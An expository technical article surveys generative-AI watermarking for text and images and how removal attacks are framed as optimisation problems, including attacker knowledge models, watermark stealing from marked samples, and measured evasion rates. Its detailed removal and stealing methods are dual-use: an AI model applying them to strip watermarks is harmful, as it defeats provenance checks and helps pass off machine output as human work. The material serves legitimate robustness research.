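# Formal attack optimisation against generative AI watermarks

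## How generated text and images are watermarked and checked

A watermark for generative AI is a statistical signal in the text or images that a model produces. People do not notice it, but a detector with the right secret key can find it and so trace the content to the model's provider. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) report in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that Google marks the output of its Gemini models this way and that the European Union's AI Act calls for machine-readable marking of generated content.

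Instead of watermarking, a provider could keep a copy of everything its model generates or train a classifier to detect machine-made content, but Zhao and colleagues find problems with both. Records take storage, expose private conversations and cannot cover open models. Developers have tested their classifiers' error rates only on limited data sets, and those rates are seldom below one in a thousand. With a watermark, the provider chooses the signal and can therefore calculate how often it would appear in unmarked content by chance.

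Anyone who wants to pass off machine output as human work has a reason to remove its watermark. Developers usually test a watermark against a handful of known attacks and report that it survived. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a given attack is the best possible one, so surviving it is little evidence that the watermark would survive a stronger attack.

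### Three procedures and a statistical test

Lukas and colleagues divide a watermarking method into three procedures, and *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) applies the same division to text. Key generation produces the watermark key, which is secret random data. Embedding takes the generator, the key and a message, and returns a version of the generator whose outputs all carry the watermark. Embedding may change any part of the generation process, including a final step that edits the finished output. Verification takes one item of content and the key, extracts any message it finds and returns a p-value. The message can hold information, such as a user's number or the model's version (a multi-bit watermark), or only indicate that a watermark is present (a zero-bit watermark).

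The p-value comes from a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the content has no watermark and so bears no relation to the key. If that is true, the p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. The provider fixes a threshold in advance, and the detector flags everything whose p-value falls below it. Since the p-values of unmarked content are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.01 gives a false positive rate (the share of unmarked items wrongly flagged) of 1%.

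Studies use very different p-value thresholds for detecting a watermark. Lukas and colleagues use 0.01, while Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, use 0.000001. To evade detection, an attacker must raise the p-value above 0.01 in the first case but only above 0.000001 in the second, so the same attack looks more successful in a study that tolerates fewer false alarms.

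Researchers also define the false positive rate differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) averages it over a distribution of unmarked images and measures it on large data sets because simulated low rates have turned out to be misleading. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that for any fixed item, however unusual, the chance over random keys that the detector flags it stays below the stated rate. This is safer for a student with unusual prose, since an average can hide a group of writers whom the detector flags far too often.

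### Green lists

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw the next token at random. The green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

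A hash function combines the previous token and the key into a seed for a random number generator. The random numbers split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction g of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. The method then adds a constant to the score of every green token, and the model samples as usual. The split usually changes from one position to the next because the previous token changes.

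The added constant has the most effect when several next tokens are about equally likely, because a modest constant is then enough to shift the choice toward green tokens. When one token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the constant changes almost nothing, so the text keeps its quality but carries almost no watermark signal at that point.

Checking a text does not require the language model at all. With the key, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green; call that count G. Somebody who writes without any knowledge of the key hits the green list with probability g each time, so G should lie near gT, with a variance of T g (1 − g). The score is the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

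z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

An unmarked passage of T = 200 tokens with g = 0.5 should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts G = 140, then z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66, which has a p-value of about 8 in a billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so the detector flags the passage. To get below the threshold, an attacker would have to turn at least 12 green tokens red, reducing the count to 128.

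Marked text usually exceeds the threshold by a wider margin. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages at g = 0.5 with a small open model, OPT-1.3B, the count averaged 159.5 and 98.4% of the passages crossed z = 4. The misses were mainly low-entropy passages, where the model had little choice about what came next, typically because it was reciting memorised human text.

Each token determines the green list for the next one, so changing one word may turn both that word and its successor red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out the worst case for a 1,000-token text in which every token starts out green. If an attacker with complete knowledge of the watermark changes 200 tokens, at most 400 turn red, and z is still about 6.3. By the same arithmetic, getting z below 4 takes 219 edits that each turn two tokens red. An attacker who cannot see the lists turns, on average,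 only half as many tokens red with the same number of edits.

The formula treats tokens as independent draws, but they are not fully independent. When a phrase recurs, its tokens get the same colours each time, so a phrase that is mostly green by chance raises the score with every repeat. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a p-value of 10⁻²¹ for an unmarked 256-token passage about a genus of insects, which was full of repeated word fragments. Scoring each repeated sequence only once corrects this, and in the experiments of *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) it brought the observed false positive rate back to the theoretical one. *ByteMark* (2026), which presents a watermark that works on bytes instead of tokens, measures the error on ordinary human writing. At a threshold of z = 2, theory predicts 2.28% false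 positives, but a detector that counted every repeat flagged 5.1% of Chinese texts and 4.0% of German ones. Even without repeats, the z-score is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) obtains an exact test by drawing each token's colour independently, whereas the original method fixes the size of the green list.

### Keyed sampling

Other text watermarks keep the model's probabilities but use a secret key to choose each token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, Gumbel-max sampling. The key and the last few tokens assign every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The model then outputs the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is that token's probability, so an unlikely token wins only if its R is extremely close to 1. Averaged over keys, each token still comes up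 with probability exactly p, which is why researchers call the scheme distortion-free. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) proves this property for a sampler of the same kind. The chosen tokens tend to have unusually high values of R, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. For unmarked text this sum averages 1 per token and follows a known gamma distribution, which gives an exact p-value as long as contexts do not repeat. Marked text scores higher, by a margin that grows with its entropy. Because a given prompt and key always yield the same answer, Sander and colleagues switch at random between two keys to add variety. SynthID-Text, the scheme in Gemini, chooses each token by a knockout tournament, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The model draws a pool of candidate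 tokens, keyed random scores decide each pairing, and the winner of the final round goes into the text.

### Marks on finished images and marks in the starting noise

Post-hoc methods watermark an image after it has been generated. One neural network, the encoder, makes faint changes to the pixels to encode a string of bits, and another, the decoder, reads the bits back. Gowal and colleagues trained Google's encoder and decoder to make detection as reliable as possible while keeping the visible difference between the original and marked images under a set limit. They chose a post-hoc method because one encoder can serve every image model the company has or will have. The drawback is that the encoder always alters the image slightly.

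To decide whether an image is watermarked, Gesny and Giboulot take the decoder's raw output, one number per bit, and measure the angle between that list of numbers and the secret message. For an unmarked image, the list should point in a random direction. The chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the message has a closed-form formula, which gives the p-value. Gesny and Giboulot also criticise these learned systems because nothing in them works as a watermark key in the classical sense, so publishing the decoder reveals the whole secret.

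A diffusion model generates an image by starting with an array of random noise and removing the noise step by step. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the mark in the starting array, by writing a pattern of concentric rings into its Fourier transform (its breakdown into spatial frequencies). The model then runs as normal. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion process in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then measures how far its rings are from those of the key. For an unmarked image, the recovered array looks like Gaussian noise, so the distance follows a known distribution and an improbably small distance gives a small p-value. The mark affects the layout of the scene instead of being overlaid on the pixels. It also tolerates rotation, because rotating the image only rotates the rings onto themselves.

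The pattern has to resemble noise, or the images get worse. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) found that Tree-Ring's rings lower both quality and variety. They also found that Gaussian Shading's images for a given prompt look too much alike, because it takes all its starting noise from one fixed quadrant of the possible values. Their own scheme sets only the signs of the noise values, plus or minus, using a pseudorandom code. This is a cryptographic construction whose output looks random without the key, but which the key holder can recognise even after many errors. The provider chooses an upper bound on the false positive rate when generating the key, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector stays within it.

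Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, retrain the last stage of the image generator so that every image it produces contains a bit string. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) treats this fine-tuning approach and the starting-noise approach as the two main ways of marking an image during generation. Gowal and colleagues point to a practical drawback of starting-noise marks. Detecting them requires reversing the diffusion process, which takes a lot of computation, and they expect providers to run detection far more often than embedding.

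### What counts as removing a watermark

A removal attack is a change to marked content meant to stop the detector from flagging it while keeping its quality. The evasion rate is the share of marked items that the detector no longer flags after the attack. Many studies report the complement, the true positive rate, which is the share the detector still flags at a threshold with a fixed false positive rate. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) holds the false positive rate at 1% throughout. In its main test, a green-list watermark had a true positive rate of 0.993 on untouched text and 0.485 after the heavier of two automatic paraphrases, an evasion rate of 51.5%. The attack does not account for all of this, because the detector missed 0.7% of the marked texts before they were paraphrased.

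Some papers summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which pools all possible thresholds, instead of fixing the false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues consider this measure too blunt because a provider cares only about thresholds with false positive rates far below 1%, which cover a very small part of the curve. They also object to studies that pick a new threshold for each kind of image change, since a provider has to choose one threshold and use it for all of them.

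Evasion alone is a useless measure of an attack, because anyone can reach nearly 100% by discarding the content. For example, an attacker could replace a marked essay with a page of the telephone directory. The page is independent of the watermark key, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, as Zhao and colleagues define it, flags it with a probability of at most 1%. The attack therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time, whatever the watermark. More generally, Zhao and colleagues note that no scheme with a low false positive rate can be robust to a change whose output does not depend on its input. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) adds that an attacker without the key cannot expect to succeed with a probability above one minus the false positive rate, a limit that discarding the content already reaches.

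An attack therefore counts as successful only if the content keeps its quality. A quality function measures this by scoring how good the attacked content is or how close it stays to the original. Lukas and colleagues call a watermark robust when an attacker can evade detection only by substantially degrading the image. Diaa and colleagues count a rewrite as a success only if it both escapes the detector and clears a quality threshold. Gunn and colleagues also require the attacker to have weaker means than the provider, because someone who can generate equally good images independently has no need to remove a watermark.

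There is much less agreement on which number should measure quality. Gesny and Giboulot use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. Gowal and colleagues rely on such measures to compare versions of a watermark, but they ask people to judge whether a change is visible.

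## Removal written as an optimisation problem

Before Lukas and colleagues, researchers had used knowledge of how watermarks work to break them in image classifiers, but they had to craft each attack by hand for one particular method. Since a hand-made attack leaves open whether a better one exists, Lukas and colleagues proposed writing the attacker's goal as a formula and having a computer search for the attack that scores highest under it. A better attack is then one with a higher score. The search may stop short of the maximum, so the best possible attack is at least as good as the one it finds and may be better.

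### Three forms of the objective

Let x be a marked text or image and f an attack that turns it into y = f(x). The detector flags y when its p-value under the key k, written p(y, k), is below a threshold ρ. The quality function Q(x, y) gives higher values to better results. Evasion and quality usually conflict, so the attacker must decide how to balance them.

One option is to maximise evasion subject to a quality floor, q:

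maximise Pr[p(f(x), k) ≥ ρ] subject to Q(x, f(x)) ≥ q

Pr is the probability over marked items and over any random choices the attack makes. *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for text. The detector outputs 1 for a flagged text and 0 otherwise, and the attacker tries to minimise the average output while keeping the similarity in meaning above a floor. The average is the share of texts flagged, so minimising it maximises the evasion rate. The attacker cannot compute this objective without access to the detector, which it lacks, so the researchers use the objective to score the attack afterwards.

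The attacker can also fix evasion as a requirement and look for the smallest change that meets it:

minimise D(x, y) subject to p(y, k) ≥ ρ

Here D measures distortion. Gesny and Giboulot use the sum of squared pixel changes, so minimising D maximises the peak signal-to-noise ratio. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 40 decibels means a typical change of 1% of the range. At 60 decibels the typical change is 0.1%, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. Gesny and Giboulot use a fixed detection threshold, rather than comparing watermarks by their p-values after an attack, because a detector in use always has one. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (2025) approximates the same objective by exhaustive search. It runs each attack over its whole range of settings and reports the undetected image with the highest signal-to-noise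 ratio.

A third option has no hard limit on either quantity and adds them up:

maximise E[p(y, k) + Q(x, y)]

E is the expected value, or average. Lukas and colleagues use this sum for images, and Diaa and colleagues use it for text. The sum suits automated search because even a small gain in either term raises the score, but a high p-value can also make up for poor quality.

### Averaging over the unknown key

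All three formulas contain the key k, which the attacker usually does not have. An attacker who knows the key-generation procedure can, however, draw surrogate keys from it and look for an attack that works well on average. In the version for text by Diaa and colleagues, the objective becomes:

maximise over θ: E[p(f_θ(x), k′, m′) + Q(f_θ(x), x)]

The attacker adjusts θ, the parameters of a paraphrasing model. The average runs over surrogate keys k′, messages m′ and prompts. For each draw, the attacker watermarks their own model with k′ and m′, and x is that model's answer to the prompt. The average includes prompts because the attack has to work on texts the attacker has not yet seen.

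If the provider's key comes from the same distribution as the surrogate keys, an attack that does well against the surrogates on average should usually do well against the real key. Lukas and colleagues note that this reasoning is weaker when key generation depends on the provider's own model. The attacker then has to substitute a weaker public model and cannot check beforehand that the attack will work against the real key.

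An attacker who does not know the key must use a single attack for every key, so its average score cannot exceed that of an attacker who knows each key and tailors the attack to it. For example, when editing green-list text, an attacker without the key turns only half as many tokens red per edit as one who knows it.

### Robustness as a limit on the attacker's success

Diaa and colleagues use the same quantities to define robustness. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust against a paraphrasing method f if

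Pr[p(y, k, m) ≥ ρ and Q(x, y) > δ] < ε

where m is the hidden message, δ is the quality that a rewrite has to exceed and ε is the success rate that the provider will tolerate. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, fewer than 5% of rewrites may both escape detection and score above 0.9. To claim robustness against a whole class of attacks, the provider has to show that the inequality holds for every f in the class, including the best one. Testing the claim therefore means looking for the optimal attack.

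An attack succeeds only if the same item both evades detection and keeps its quality. Suppose an attacker deletes half the essays in a batch and leaves the rest untouched. The evasion rate is about 50% and the average quality is 50%, but the attacker has not removed the watermark from any usable essay.

Diaa and colleagues also give a definition in words, which is stricter than the formula. It requires that a rewrite that preserves quality also keep the watermark with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose that 10% of rewrites clear the quality threshold and half of those evade detection. The formula gives a success rate of 5%, but the rate among good rewrites is 50%. The second rate matters more if the attacker can try again, because judging quality does not require the key, so the attacker could discard bad rewrites until a good one turned up.

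*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) gives a newer definition that keeps the joint condition and adds the limits of the test. Under this definition, a watermark is robust against a named attack, with a fixed amount of effort, at a stated false positive rate and quality floor. An attacker who held the provider's detector and key evaded detection on 85.4% of texts marked with k-SwordStamp, the paper's most robust scheme. Only 46.5% of those rewrites kept enough of the content, so the success rate under the joint condition was 39.7%. The attack did not check quality when it chose among candidate rewrites, and one designed for the joint condition might do better.

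### The best attack depends on the form

Suppose a researcher has tested three attacks on the same watermark and measured evasion and quality on scales from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Evasion | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

B has the highest sum. With a quality floor of 0.9, only C qualifies. If the attacker instead requires evasion of at least 0.95 and then maximises quality, the best choice is A. Simply adding the two scores weights quality and evasion equally. If quality has less than 0.6 times the weight of evasion, A has the highest weighted sum, and if it has more than three times the weight, C does.

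The organisers of a watermark-removal competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 scored each entry on the share of images still flagged and on loss of quality, then combined the two into a total. Lower scores were better. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report scores for three successive versions of their entry. The detection score rose from 0.023 to 0.033 to 0.037, while the quality loss fell from 0.192 to 0.161 to 0.153. The total improved from 0.193 to 0.165 to 0.157, so the version that removed the fewest watermarks had the best total. To within rounding, the totals equal the straight-line distance from a perfect score of zero on both measures, so changes in the larger score affect the total more. For the middle version, a small reduction in quality loss improved the total about five times as much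 as an equal reduction in the detection score.

Researchers can avoid choosing an exchange rate between evasion and quality by reporting the Pareto front, which consists of the attacks that no other tested attack beats on both. A, B and C are all on it, but a fourth attack with evasion 0.85 and quality 0.80 would not be, because B is better on both. Lukas and colleagues plot such a front for each image watermark they test, and Diaa and colleagues do so for text.

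The front can contain attacks that no weighted sum would select. If B were replaced with an attack that has evasion 0.75 and quality 0.83, neither A nor C would beat the new attack on both measures, and it would be the best choice for a quality floor of 0.8. But it would beat A on a weighted sum only if quality counted at least 1.85 times as much as evasion, and C only if quality counted at most 1.25 times as much. These conditions can't both hold, so A or C would always score higher.

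*Mark My Words*, a benchmark for text watermarks (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), would leave this attack off its frontier. It draws straight lines between the outermost attacks, on the grounds that an attacker can reach any point on a line, on average, by using one attack on some texts and its neighbour on the rest. But an average can hide what happens to each text. One of the lines could run from leaving the text alone to returning an empty string, and an even mix of those two would leave half the texts watermarked and delete the other half, which is useless to the attacker.

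Being on the Pareto front is also weak evidence that an attack works well. Leaving the content unchanged is usually on the front, because nothing else matches its quality. In tests by Diaa and colleagues, a general-purpose commercial model given a simple prompt to paraphrase was on the front for a green-list watermark, although it evaded detection on fewer than 90% of texts. The front covers only attacks that someone has tried, so a new attack can push old ones off it.

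### What counts as evasion

The sum uses the raw p-value, but a provider only checks whether the p-value is above the threshold, so the sum can rank a successful attack below doing nothing. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and an attack raises every p-value from almost 0 to 0.02 while leaving quality at 0.90. The attack evades detection every time, but its sum is 0.92. Doing nothing leaves the p-value near 0 and quality at 1, for a sum of about 1.00. If each successful evasion counted as 1 instead, the attack would score 1.90 and doing nothing would still score 1.00. The raw p-value is useful in practice because it shows whether a search is getting closer to the threshold. Diaa and colleagues use the raw p-value in their objective, but they sort candidate rewrites into successes and failures by whether their p-values cross the threshold.

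Attacks on image watermarks that encode bits can also change too many bits. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiBRA* that maximising the number of decoded bits that differ from the secret message can produce an inverted message, which is as unlikely to arise by chance as the original. For a 32-bit message, a two-sided test, which looks for unusually low as well as unusually high agreement, gives a complete inversion a p-value of about 5 in 10 billion. An unmarked image should match about half the bits, so *Where Does the Watermark Hide?* (2026) scores removal as 1 − 2|b − 0.5|, where b is the share of wrong bits. The score is highest at b = 0.5 and falls to zero for both an intact and an inverted message.

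This measure has to apply to each image separately. If half the images keep the full message and the other half have it inverted, the average share of wrong bits is 0.5, but a two-sided detector still flags every image.

Averages over keys can mislead in the same way. An attack with 90% average evasion over ten keys might always succeed against nine of them and never against the tenth, so a provider using the tenth key would be safe from it. Lukas and colleagues report means over three secret keys, which is too few to rule out such cases. A robustness certificate, by contrast, concerns the worst case because it must cover every attack within its stated limit.

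### What counts as quality

Most studies measure how close the attacked content is to the marked original. *Watermarks in the Sand* instead defines quality as a function of the prompt and the answer, with no reference to the marked text. It gives the example of a student who wants to remove the watermark from an essay and does not need a paraphrase, because a different essay that would get the same grade will do. This definition allows far more rewrites, so a watermark can be robust when rewrites have to stay close to the original and fail when they only have to answer the prompt equally well. The appropriate measure depends on the use. Someone passing on a news report may need to keep its particular facts, in which case a different report of equal quality is no substitute.

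The two measures are easy to confuse. In the objective of Diaa and colleagues, Q compares the rewrite with the marked text, but the main quality score in their results comes from a language model that grades the rewrite as an answer to the original prompt. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum use separate scores for how much of the marked text's content survives an attack and how well a marked text reads on its own.

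For images, the usual reference is the marked image, because the attacker never sees an unmarked version and for some watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, none exists. Gesny and Giboulot embed every watermark at a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels and measure attacks against the marked image. If an attacker recovered the exact original, the measured distortion would still be 42 decibels.

A distortion measure can also fail to reflect how noticeable a change is. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, changing every pixel by 1% of the range gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. Turning a black patch of about 10 by 10 pixels white gives the same ratio, though the patch is much easier to notice. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* adds a measure of the largest changes for this reason. An, Ding and colleagues (2024) combine eight measures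 in *WAVES*, a benchmark for image watermarks, because they consider no single one sufficient. They put the measures on a common scale by setting each one's 10th percentile across all their attacked images to 0.1 and its 90th to 0.9. An attack's quality score therefore depends partly on which other attacks are in the benchmark.

For text, Piet and colleagues use a language model as the judge because human ratings are too expensive at scale. They acknowledge that such judges tend to favour long answers and their own output. They rejected perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, because it favours repetition. Diaa and colleagues warn that their judge may not agree with people, and their measures gave conflicting results when they compared a tuned paraphraser with the untuned version of the same model. The median grade was 0.92 for both. In direct comparisons with unmarked answers,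 the median verdict was a win for the tuned version and a loss for the untuned one, but the tuned version had worse perplexity (6.69 against 4.74).

Optimisation makes errors in the quality measure more serious, because the search will exploit any flaw that raises the score. *Watermarks in the Sand* guards against this by grading the finished texts with a different model from those that guided the attack.

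### What "optimal" refers to

An attack can only be optimal within some class of attacks. If the class contains every possible change, it includes throwing the content away and writing something equally good from scratch. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum exclude this by giving the attacker a weaker language model than the provider's. A narrower class makes the problem easier to solve but limits the conclusion. For example, finding the best attack among small pixel changes doesn't show whether the watermark survives cropping or rotation. The class also includes a limit on how much the attacker can search. In the same study, an attacker with the key evaded detection on 29.6% of texts when it could consider four candidate rewrites at each step, and on 85.4% with the largest search budget.

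The objective must also be fixed, because otherwise A, B and C could each be called the best attack. The attacker's knowledge must be fixed too. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tested attacks on texts marked with k-SwordStamp, with a false positive rate of 5% and at least 90% of the content preserved. The strongest attack without access to the key or detector succeeded on 10.8% of texts. With that access, the success rate reached 39.7%.

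## What the attacker is assumed to know

Access to the key and the detector nearly quadrupled the attack success rate against k-SwordStamp, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify what the attacker knows. An attacker may know the watermarking algorithm, meaning the procedures for key generation, embedding and verification. They may have the watermark key or the weights of the provider's generator, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. They may have marked samples, which are other texts or images made with the same key. They may also see the detector's results for content they submit.

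Anyone with the algorithm and the key can usually run the detector, and anyone who can prompt the model can collect marked samples. An attacker who has the weights and the code may not need a removal attack. Green lists and keyed sampling act only when the model picks a token, and Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that such an attacker can rewrite that step and get unmarked text of the same quality.

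### The usual labels

Diaa and colleagues define the common labels by what access the attacker has to the provider's model and detector, and by whether the attacker knows the algorithm. The table uses their definitions. A dash marks anything a label does not specify.

| Label | Algorithm | Key | Generator's weights | Marked samples | Detector's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | – | No | No | No | – |
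| Black-box | – | No | No | Yes, by querying the model | – |
| White-box | – | No | Yes | – | – |
| Online | – | No | – | – | Yes |
| Offline | – | No | – | – | No |
| Adaptive | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Non-adaptive | No | No | – | – | – |

Several of these labels can apply to the same attacker, and Diaa and colleagues mostly study one who is no-box, offline and adaptive. A no-box attacker has the marked text they want to clean, but no other marked texts to learn from.

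Other papers use the same words differently. In *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the adaptive attacker also has public collections of marked text, and even the non-adaptive attacker may know the algorithm but makes edits that ignore it. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its attack adaptive because it changes its approach from token to token, although the attacker does not know the watermark's settings. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2026) uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the access of whoever embeds the watermark. *Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses its own labels, such as "color-blind" and "color-adaptive".

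### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, requires a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. For a text watermark, this means the provider only has to hide the seed of a random number generator, according to the blog post *Text Watermarking* (2026). *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) and *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) both present attacks under this assumption. The principle is harder to apply to the learned image watermarks that Gesny and Giboulot criticised, because the whole decoder network would have to count as the key.

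There is a good case for testing a watermark as if its method were public, even when the provider keeps it secret. Employees can leak the method, and Carmona and colleagues cite research that identified undisclosed watermarking schemes from a few queries. A leaked method is also harder to replace than a leaked key, because a provider can generate a new key for future text but may have to design a new method. The largest providers have already disclosed much about their methods. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) identifies its method as a version of SynthID-Text, and Google and OpenAI have also explained theirs.

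One argument against testing a watermark against an attacker who knows its exact settings is that no such attacker may exist. If nobody outside the company knows the settings, a watermark that fails this test might still resist everyone else. Outside researchers also can't run the test on a deployed system whose settings are secret. Carmona and colleagues used the released version of SynthID-Text because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI deploy are not public, so their results apply to the design and only indirectly to the products.

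This objection limits what a successful attack proves about a particular product. It gives less support to a provider's claim that a watermark is robust, because a claim that depends on secrecy fails once the method leaks, and the provider may not notice the leak.

### Why more knowledge cannot weaken the best attack

An attacker who learns something new can always ignore it. To put this formally, treat an attack strategy as a rule that turns what the attacker knows into a modified text. Let K be everything one attacker knows, and let J be a part of K. Every rule that uses only J is also available to somebody who knows K, so

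best success rate with K ≥ best success rate with J

as long as the objective, the attack class and the limit on effort stay the same. If an attacker with very little knowledge can remove a watermark, better-informed attackers can too, which is why Diaa and colleagues recommend that defenders deal with no-box attackers first. In the other direction, a proof that no well-informed attack works also covers attackers who know less. A single failed attack does not, since it may not have been the best one.

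The inequality holds for the best attack, but the attacks researchers run can get worse with more information. Carmona and colleagues tested both forgery and removal on their own watermark, KeyedLex. When a forger knew the design and had 200 marked texts, the detector accepted 33% of the forgeries. With 1,000 marked texts, the rate fell to 22%. The forger could have matched the first result by discarding 800 texts, so its method did not make the best use of the larger set.

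### Twelve swaps or sixty

The earlier 200-token passage, with 140 green tokens, half the vocabulary green and a threshold of z = 4, shows how much knowing the green list helps an attacker. Suppose the green list is fixed for the whole text, so that changing a token affects only that token's colour. An attacker who knows the list needs only 12 green-to-red swaps, which leave 128 green tokens and lower z to 3.96.

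An attacker who doesn't know the list might replace tokens at random. The token they remove is green with probability 140/200 = 0.7, and the new one is green with probability 0.5. Each replacement therefore removes 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 green tokens on average, and removing 12 takes about 12 / 0.2 = 60 replacements, or 30% of the passage. Since the count varies by chance, 60 replacements succeed only about 54% of the time. Succeeding 95% of the time takes about 110 replacements, more than half the passage.

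Neither count measures text quality. The informed attacker can choose the 12 easiest swaps from 140 green tokens, while the uninformed attacker has to damage far more of the text.

Uninformed edits can still badly weaken a real watermark. OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that its detector identifies about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Writing for the newspaper China Science Daily, 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. The signal in textGrain depends on the surrounding words as well as the key, so one replacement can also disturb the signal in the tokens that follow, which does not happen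 with a fixed list.

### Learning the list from marked text

An attacker without the key can estimate the green list, and even a rough estimate helps. Suppose the estimate has an 80% chance of being right about each token, and the attacker replaces tokens it marks green with tokens it marks red. About 90% of the removed tokens really are green, and so are 20% of the replacements. Each swap then removes about 0.7 green tokens, so about 17 swaps are enough on average.

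Watermark stealing uses marked samples to estimate which tokens the watermark favours, known as green tokens. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and recorded which tokens tended to follow which others. They compared these frequencies with those in an ordinary model's text. A token that was much more common in the marked text was probably green in that context. They then had a paraphrasing model rewrite other marked texts while avoiding the probable green tokens. Collecting the responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Their attacker knew the algorithm and its settings but had neither the key nor access to the detector.

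The main target was a watermark whose green list depends on the current token and the three before it. A rewrite counted as a success only if it escaped a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and scored at least 0.7 for similarity in meaning. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the ordinary paraphraser succeeded at most 3% of the time, and the version with stolen information succeeded 76% to 90% of the time. Against a fixed green list, the stolen information raised the average success rate from 7% to 82%. Quality suffered; in one setting, average similarity among the successful rewrites fell from 0.93 to 0.86 and perplexity rose from 3.85 to 6.95.

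The number of samples an attacker needs depends on how often the same green list recurs. With a fixed list, every marked token is evidence about the same list. Carmona and colleagues gave a forger 200 marked texts from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the detector accepted 89% of the forgeries, compared with 5% from a control that favoured a random list. When the list depends on several preceding tokens, most contexts are rare, so the lists are harder to learn. Jovanović and colleagues found that their forgeries of such a watermark stopped improving at around 10,000 responses. But edits to the text are also more likely to change a list that depends on more tokens. Against a watermark that combined three preceding tokens by adding their hash values, the ordinary paraphraser already succeeded 71% to 92% of the time.

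Zhang and colleagues removed the assumption that the attacker knows the watermark's settings. Their attack makes several estimates of the lists, each based on a different guess about which preceding tokens matter, and chooses among them as it writes each new token. In forgery tests, it did as well with 2,000 marked texts as the 2024 method did with 10,000. Keeping the settings secret made forgery only somewhat harder in these tests. For watermarks that depend on a single token one to three places back, the detector separated forgeries from unmarked text almost perfectly when the attacker had the right guess, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The adaptive attack, which lacked that knowledge, reached 0.86 to 0.91.

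To remove watermarks, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 marked texts against three schemes, including a green-list scheme and SynthID-Text. The area under the detector's ROC curve fell to 0.55 or less, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Much of the drop came from the paraphraser. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found only 3% to 27% of texts after ordinary paraphrasing, and using the stolen information reduced this to between 0% and 4%. These figures do not account for text quality, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method damages the text relatively heavily.

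Researchers disagree about whether stealing works on watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities. Guo and colleagues hold that it does not, because such watermarks have no lasting bias toward particular tokens. That is true on average across keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Li Xiang, who is first author on the textGrain paper, gave 樊 an example. If half the possible keys give the word "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%, the average is 50%, but each key is biased. An attacker could learn that bias if the same context came up often enough.

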